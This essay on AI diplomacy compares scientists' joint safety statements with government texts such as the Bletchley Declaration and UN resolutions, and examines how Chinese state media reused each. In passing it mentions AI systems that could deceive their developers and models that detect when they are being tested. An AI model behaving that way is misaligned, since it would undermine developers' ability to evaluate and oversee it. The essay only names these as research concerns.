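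| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote; more than 140 co-sponsors | To help developing countries build and use AI |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China but not the United States or Britain | To pursue six priorities, including safe and inclusive AI |

The Bletchley Declaration is the fairest government statement to compare with an IDAIS statement. The scientists had met at Ditchley about two weeks earlier, and both groups were worried about misuse and loss of control. The scientists wanted governments to register models and require audits, but the governments promised little beyond further cooperation. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that countries might classify risks "where appropriate" and that their policies may differ with "national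 circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so any government could join without changing a law. The governments also wrote of protecting human rights, which the scientists at Ditchley did not mention.

Britain gave China only partial recognition. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and several AI companies agreed that working together on safety testing was important, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

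The United States proposed the first UN resolution on AI, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China and 122 other countries co-sponsored the non-binding resolution, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). No IDAIS statement contains anything as pointed as the resolution's call for member states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports.

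A little over three months later, the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which China had proposed. Most of it concerns training, funding and technology for poorer countries. It repeatedly calls for respect for human rights, and it excludes military AI. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The clause names no country, but Beijing had used similar language to object to American restrictions on chip sales. According to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

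The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### How Beijing used the four texts

Chinese officials at first promoted their own plan more than the Bletchley Declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) never mentions the declaration, but reports that the delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks before. China's ambassador in London went through the initiative point by point in an article for *The Times*, but did not mention the declaration, which his government had just joined. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign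 Affairs reproduced his article in *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023).

Other state-owned outlets gave the declaration more weight. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quoted a Chinese law scholar who thought China's experience could guide developing countries. It also criticized Britain's plan to exclude China from some sessions. Huanqiu (2023) cited the declaration under a heading that called the UN the most suitable platform.

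The publicity for China's own UN resolution was much less restrained. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) said the resolution's adoption demonstrated China's "responsible approach and significant leadership" and that the resolution "fully embodies" the principles of Xi's initiative. Xinhua also described more than 140 countries as "saying yes", although the Assembly held no vote. It did not mention the earlier American resolution, which the Chinese one reaffirms. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put the clause about a non-discriminatory business environment in its first sentence.

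Chinese diplomats were still citing the resolution more than a year later at the OPCW, the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In a 2024 speech there, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, the Chinese delegation gave the number of co-sponsors as 143 and described the resolution as the common voice of the international community. In a 2025 speech, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, the delegation called China a responsible participant in the global governance of AI and listed the resolution among China's contributions.

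Chinese state media coverage of Paris focused on the American refusal to sign. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), a front-page article in *China Daily*'s global edition, opened with the absence of the United States and cited analysts who thought this made Xi's initiative more relevant. A foreign ministry spokesman said that signing showed China's commitment to AI governance. CGTN (2025), the international arm of the state broadcaster, and *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, also pointed out the refusal.

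None of the IDAIS statements received comparable treatment, and most of their Chinese publicity came from the signatories' own institutes. This contrast is the best available evidence that officials find governments' signatures more useful, but summits attract reporters whatever the host country's politics, and a government will naturally publicize a resolution it drafted. Without the Chinese resolution, the contrast is smaller, because Xinhua's first report on Bletchley did not mention the declaration, just as national media did not mention most IDAIS texts. Publicity also reflects what officials wanted people to believe, and nobody seems to have surveyed readers to find out whether they believed it.

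### The case that scientists' signatures cost less

Scientists cannot grant a state diplomatic recognition. When Yoshua Bengio signs a statement with Andrew Yao, he treats Yao as a colleague but does not change Canada's relations with China. Governments can offer much more, such as public meetings with leaders and state visits. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) shows Xi's special representative in Paris, vice premier Zhang Guoqing, posing with heads of state and government, and reports that President Emmanuel Macron thanked Xi for sending him. Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, where AI was only one item on the agenda, was his first to the United States since 2015, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

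Beijing already has plenty of diplomatic recognition, including a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so one more joint statement with other governments adds little. Approval from independent scientists is scarcer and may therefore be worth more. This reasoning does not fit Bletchley well, because China's invitation was in doubt until shortly before the summit. Rishi Sunak had to defend it against his own predecessor, arguing that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Because the invitation was contested, it gave China more recognition than a routine one would have.

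The second argument is that a scientist's signature doesn't bind any government. For example, American officials don't have to act differently because Stuart Russell signed a statement in Beijing. But the four intergovernmental texts bind hardly anyone either, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The United States let the Chinese resolution pass in July 2024, including its non-discrimination clause, and added Zhipu and BAAI to its export blacklist within nine months.

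Governments still face some consequences for ignoring a text they have joined. A Kenyan trade official can quote the clause to an American one and ask for an explanation. Quoting the Venice statement would be ineffective, because no American official agreed to it.

Scientists can also withdraw individually. If Beijing misused the London statement, Bengio could disown it immediately without consulting a cabinet or an ally. But the articles that had already named him would remain in print, and a Chinese colleague who shared his objections could hardly do the same in public.

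Governments can also refuse to sign, as the United States did in Paris, but their refusals make news. The American refusal probably gave Chinese newspapers a better story than a signature would have. When a Western scientist leaves an IDAIS meeting without signing, those newspapers have nothing to report. Scientists therefore risk less by refusing, and the possibility of refusing gives them some power over the wording.

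### The case that they cost more

Because readers tend to trust scientists more than diplomats, an authoritarian government might gain more from 20 sincere signatures than from 28 tactical ones.

*China Daily* has used a text by scientists in roughly this way. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reported on the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Under the subheading "Framework highlighted", the article said that China's own AI Safety Governance Framework "was highlighted for providing structured guidance" on risks. The article acknowledges that the report makes no policy recommendations, but a reader could easily conclude that Bengio and more than 100 experts had recommended China's framework.

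The example is less damaging than it first appears, because the report also had official backing, with more than 30 countries and international organizations having nominated or supported the experts, and because most of the article described the report's warnings fairly. Still, it shows that a newspaper can turn scientists' description of a policy into something close to praise. The general reply to the argument is that scientists are authorities on AI, not on China. Bengio's name makes it more believable that a machine could deceive its developers, but it doesn't support a claim that Beijing governs well unless someone confuses the two claims.

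The argument about bargaining is harder to answer. A government that dislikes giving China recognition can at least demand inspections, the release of prisoners or a promise about hacking in return, and withhold its signature or its chips until it gets them, but scientists have nothing similar to withhold.

Scott Bessent's conduct in 2026 fits this view. In April he attacked Senator Sanders for letting two Chinese academics advise Americans on regulation, and in May he was in Beijing promoting government talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September he was proposing an alert system for AI incidents, with chip export controls kept out of the discussion. Unlike Sanders or any IDAIS signatory, Bessent could decide what was open to negotiation.

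However, it isn't obvious that governments obtained much for the signatures they gave before 2026. At Bletchley, they got a later summit, support for shared research and China's agreement that AI might cause catastrophic harm. That agreement was worth having, but Beijing gave up little by signing. In March 2024 Washington got China to put its name to a resolution with strong words about human rights, and in July Beijing's own resolution was adopted without a vote. This resembles an exchange of favours, but no source describes a deal.

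Governments' power to bargain can also make agreement harder. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that American diplomats try to keep shared concerns such as climate change or space debris separate from the wider rivalry between the two countries, and often complain that China subordinates them to it. Scientists can't offer Beijing concessions on chips, so Beijing has less reason to make an agreement with them about deception in AI systems conditional on such concessions.

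The Western scientists gain the signatures of influential Chinese colleagues on proposals that Beijing has not accepted, such as foreign audits. No government has got China to agree to anything that specific. The scientists' statements don't bind anyone, so their value depends on whether those colleagues go on to argue for the proposals at home.

A third complaint is that voters can remove a prime minister who signs something foolish, but not a scientist. Governments also have procedures for deciding what to join. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member states voted in favour before the EU endorsed the Paris statement. Nobody outside an IDAIS meeting votes on the statement it produces.

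The same record shows that this accountability can be weak. The Council opened the procedure on 5 February and closed it the following evening, four days before the summit. Few voters can have heard about it, and fewer will have chosen a government because of it. More importantly, voters need control over people who act in their name, but the scientists act only in their own names, so Russell's signature doesn't commit Californians to anything. The complaint would be stronger if governments began to treat IDAIS statements as a substitute for their own decisions, but there is no sign that any has.

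The last argument is that Beijing can cite a scientists' text without being bound by it. It can point to Yao's signature as proof that China takes safety seriously and, if a foreign diplomat asks about audits, reply that Yao was speaking for himself. The problem is worse if officials privately approve the signatures. Drexel noted that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and said he would not be surprised if Yao and others had cleared a 2023 paper on AI risk "with some officials or something". He was guessing, and the paper was not an IDAIS text, but officials could have approved IDAIS signatures in the same way. He also thought that taking part in safety discussions might give China time to develop its own AI.

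Beijing can do almost the same with texts it has signed officially. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told *Time* that China's use of AI for surveillance is "perhaps somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to" in international agreements. But Beijing can't claim that a text it officially signed was somebody else's opinion. That helps critics only if they use it, and the main quotation on record so far comes from Chinese diplomats rather than critics. The diplomats cited their own resolution at the chemical weapons body.

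### The two forms side by side

The last column of the table covers only what has happened, not what either form might do in future.

| | Scientists' statement | Governments' text | Which has helped Beijing more so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Treats Chinese scientists as equals; the state gains indirectly, for instance as host | Treats the state itself as a partner, often with photographs of leaders | Governments' texts, clearly |
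| Endorsement | Similar phrases, such as "public good", but no support for a specific Chinese policy | Can include Beijing's own wording, as on a "non-discriminatory business environment" | Governments' texts |
| Omission | No mention of human rights, censorship or surveillance in the published English texts | General support for human rights, but no criticism of any government | Unclear |
| Reuse | Mostly by signatories' institutes, with a few looser uses by state bodies | By state media, the foreign ministry and diplomats, sometimes for more than a year | Governments' texts |
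| What the other side obtains | Detailed proposals that influential Chinese experts support but the state has not accepted | Vague promises from the state, and occasionally a practical arrangement | Does not apply |

The omission row is the only one where the scientists' statements may have done worse than the governments'. Governments mentioned human rights in texts that China joined, which weakens the excuse that the scientists could not have done the same. But China continued to censor the internet after joining those texts, so joining evidently required little of it.

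The evidence on the other three channels supports the same conclusion, though some of it exists only because governments hold bigger events and have more to give. It doesn't show that a scientist's signature is harmless. If a future IDAIS statement borrowed a phrase about non-discrimination, or if the signatories launched it on stage with the premier, much of the difference between scientists' and governments' signatures would disappear.

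### If governments signed the London recommendation

In London, the scientists recommended that states commit to preventing attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. Suppose the American and Chinese governments adopted this recommendation.

The first difference is that the sentence would become a promise if two governments signed it, because they would be describing their own future conduct. The scientists were telling states what to do, so nobody could accuse the scientists of failing to do it. The governments' lawyers would want to know exactly what they were agreeing to. An early question would be whether a private company that hacks for an intelligence agency counts as a non-state actor, since the English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ on this. The scientists could publish both versions without resolving the difference, but governments would have to settle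 it or choose a phrase vague enough for each to read in its own way.

Governments would probably choose hedged wording, which might read: "The two sides will cooperate, as appropriate and in line with national circumstances, to prevent AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors." This would cover the scientists' subject but omit most of what they wanted done, including a legal agreement to test models before release and delay dangerous ones. President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even when he agreed to the alert system in September, according to the technology news site ChinaTechNews.com.

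Beijing would gain more from this weak sentence than from the strong one in the scientists' text. The United States often accuses China of hacking, and in September 2026 the two governments were trading accusations about AI. Washington complained of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). With a joint promise against cyberattacks, Chinese diplomats could answer such charges by pointing out that Washington had accepted China as a partner on the issue, which they could hardly do with a statement signed by Bengio.

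Washington would benefit too. If a criminal group used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, US officials could ask Beijing to act on its promise, and a refusal would be embarrassing. Officials could also attach practical arrangements to the promise, such as the incident channel the two governments have already agreed on, whereas scientists can only recommend such arrangements.

A government signature would therefore take more to obtain in this case, but it could also achieve more. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much it achieves, which the wording alone doesn't settle. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". If a government text achieves only that, the scientists had already achieved a version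 of it in 2023 much more easily, though without acknowledgement from Trump and Xi, which matters most.

### Between a scientist and a state

Several texts fall between the two forms, and they divide the costs differently.

The global call for AI red lines is an open petition that individuals and organizations apply to sign, and the organizers check each name. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have all signed, as have BAAI and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai), both of which the United States had blacklisted before the call appeared. Signing gives the other signatories very little recognition, because a signer doesn't choose them, visit them or pose with them. The list also includes the director general of Reporters Without Borders and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and no Chinese official would want to stand beside either of them.

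Four of the best-connected Chinese signatories accepted the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, which lists systematic violations of human rights among the dangers that AI might make worse. The passage blames no government, but no IDAIS statement contains as much about human rights. In their notes, the organizers give a ban on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring as an example of a possible red line, and point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have accepted one. They add that the campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, which presumably made signing easier.

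A petition is weak because it doesn't require anyone to act. The organizers wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but the arrangements the United States and China announced in September included no red lines.

A joint statement by two organizations is closer to diplomacy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a track II dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) in Beijing in November 2025. Only Jaime Yassif, then a vice president at NTI, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary general, signed the resulting statement. Its seven requests include mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them, and frameworks against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which both sides think nobody should ever create.

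Two officers who sign for their organizations are less famous than Hinton, so their signatures give newspapers less to reuse. Readers may also be less likely to mistake them for disinterested individuals. But an organization is harder to disown than a professor, and the two sides plan to keep meeting, so each has a reason to check whether the other acts on the requests. They have also started to use the hedges of official texts, such as wanting the screening rules to be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices".

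The Singapore Consensus has the most government involvement of the three. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials. It held a second meeting in May 2026, and officials and scientists worked on the resulting text together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, an Indian ministry and China's CAICT. All of them contributed "in their individual capacities", although it is doubtful how far that description fits civil servants attending a meeting organized by another government.

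The worry about legitimacy depends mostly on who hosts the meeting. When Singapore hosts, it gets the photographs, its name on the text and the credit for bringing rivals together, so Beijing gains less recognition than it does from a meeting in Shanghai. The subject also matters, because a list of research problems, such as how to test a model that can detect it is being tested, contains little that could seem to endorse anyone's policy. Zhou Bowen, who is not a listed signatory of the Shanghai statement, joined the steering committee in Singapore with Bengio, Russell, Yao and Xue. As the head of a state-backed laboratory, he may find it easier to put his name to research priorities than to demands on governments.

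The Singapore text makes few such demands. Its contributors call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They want researchers to invent tests, but leave governments to decide whether to require any of them.
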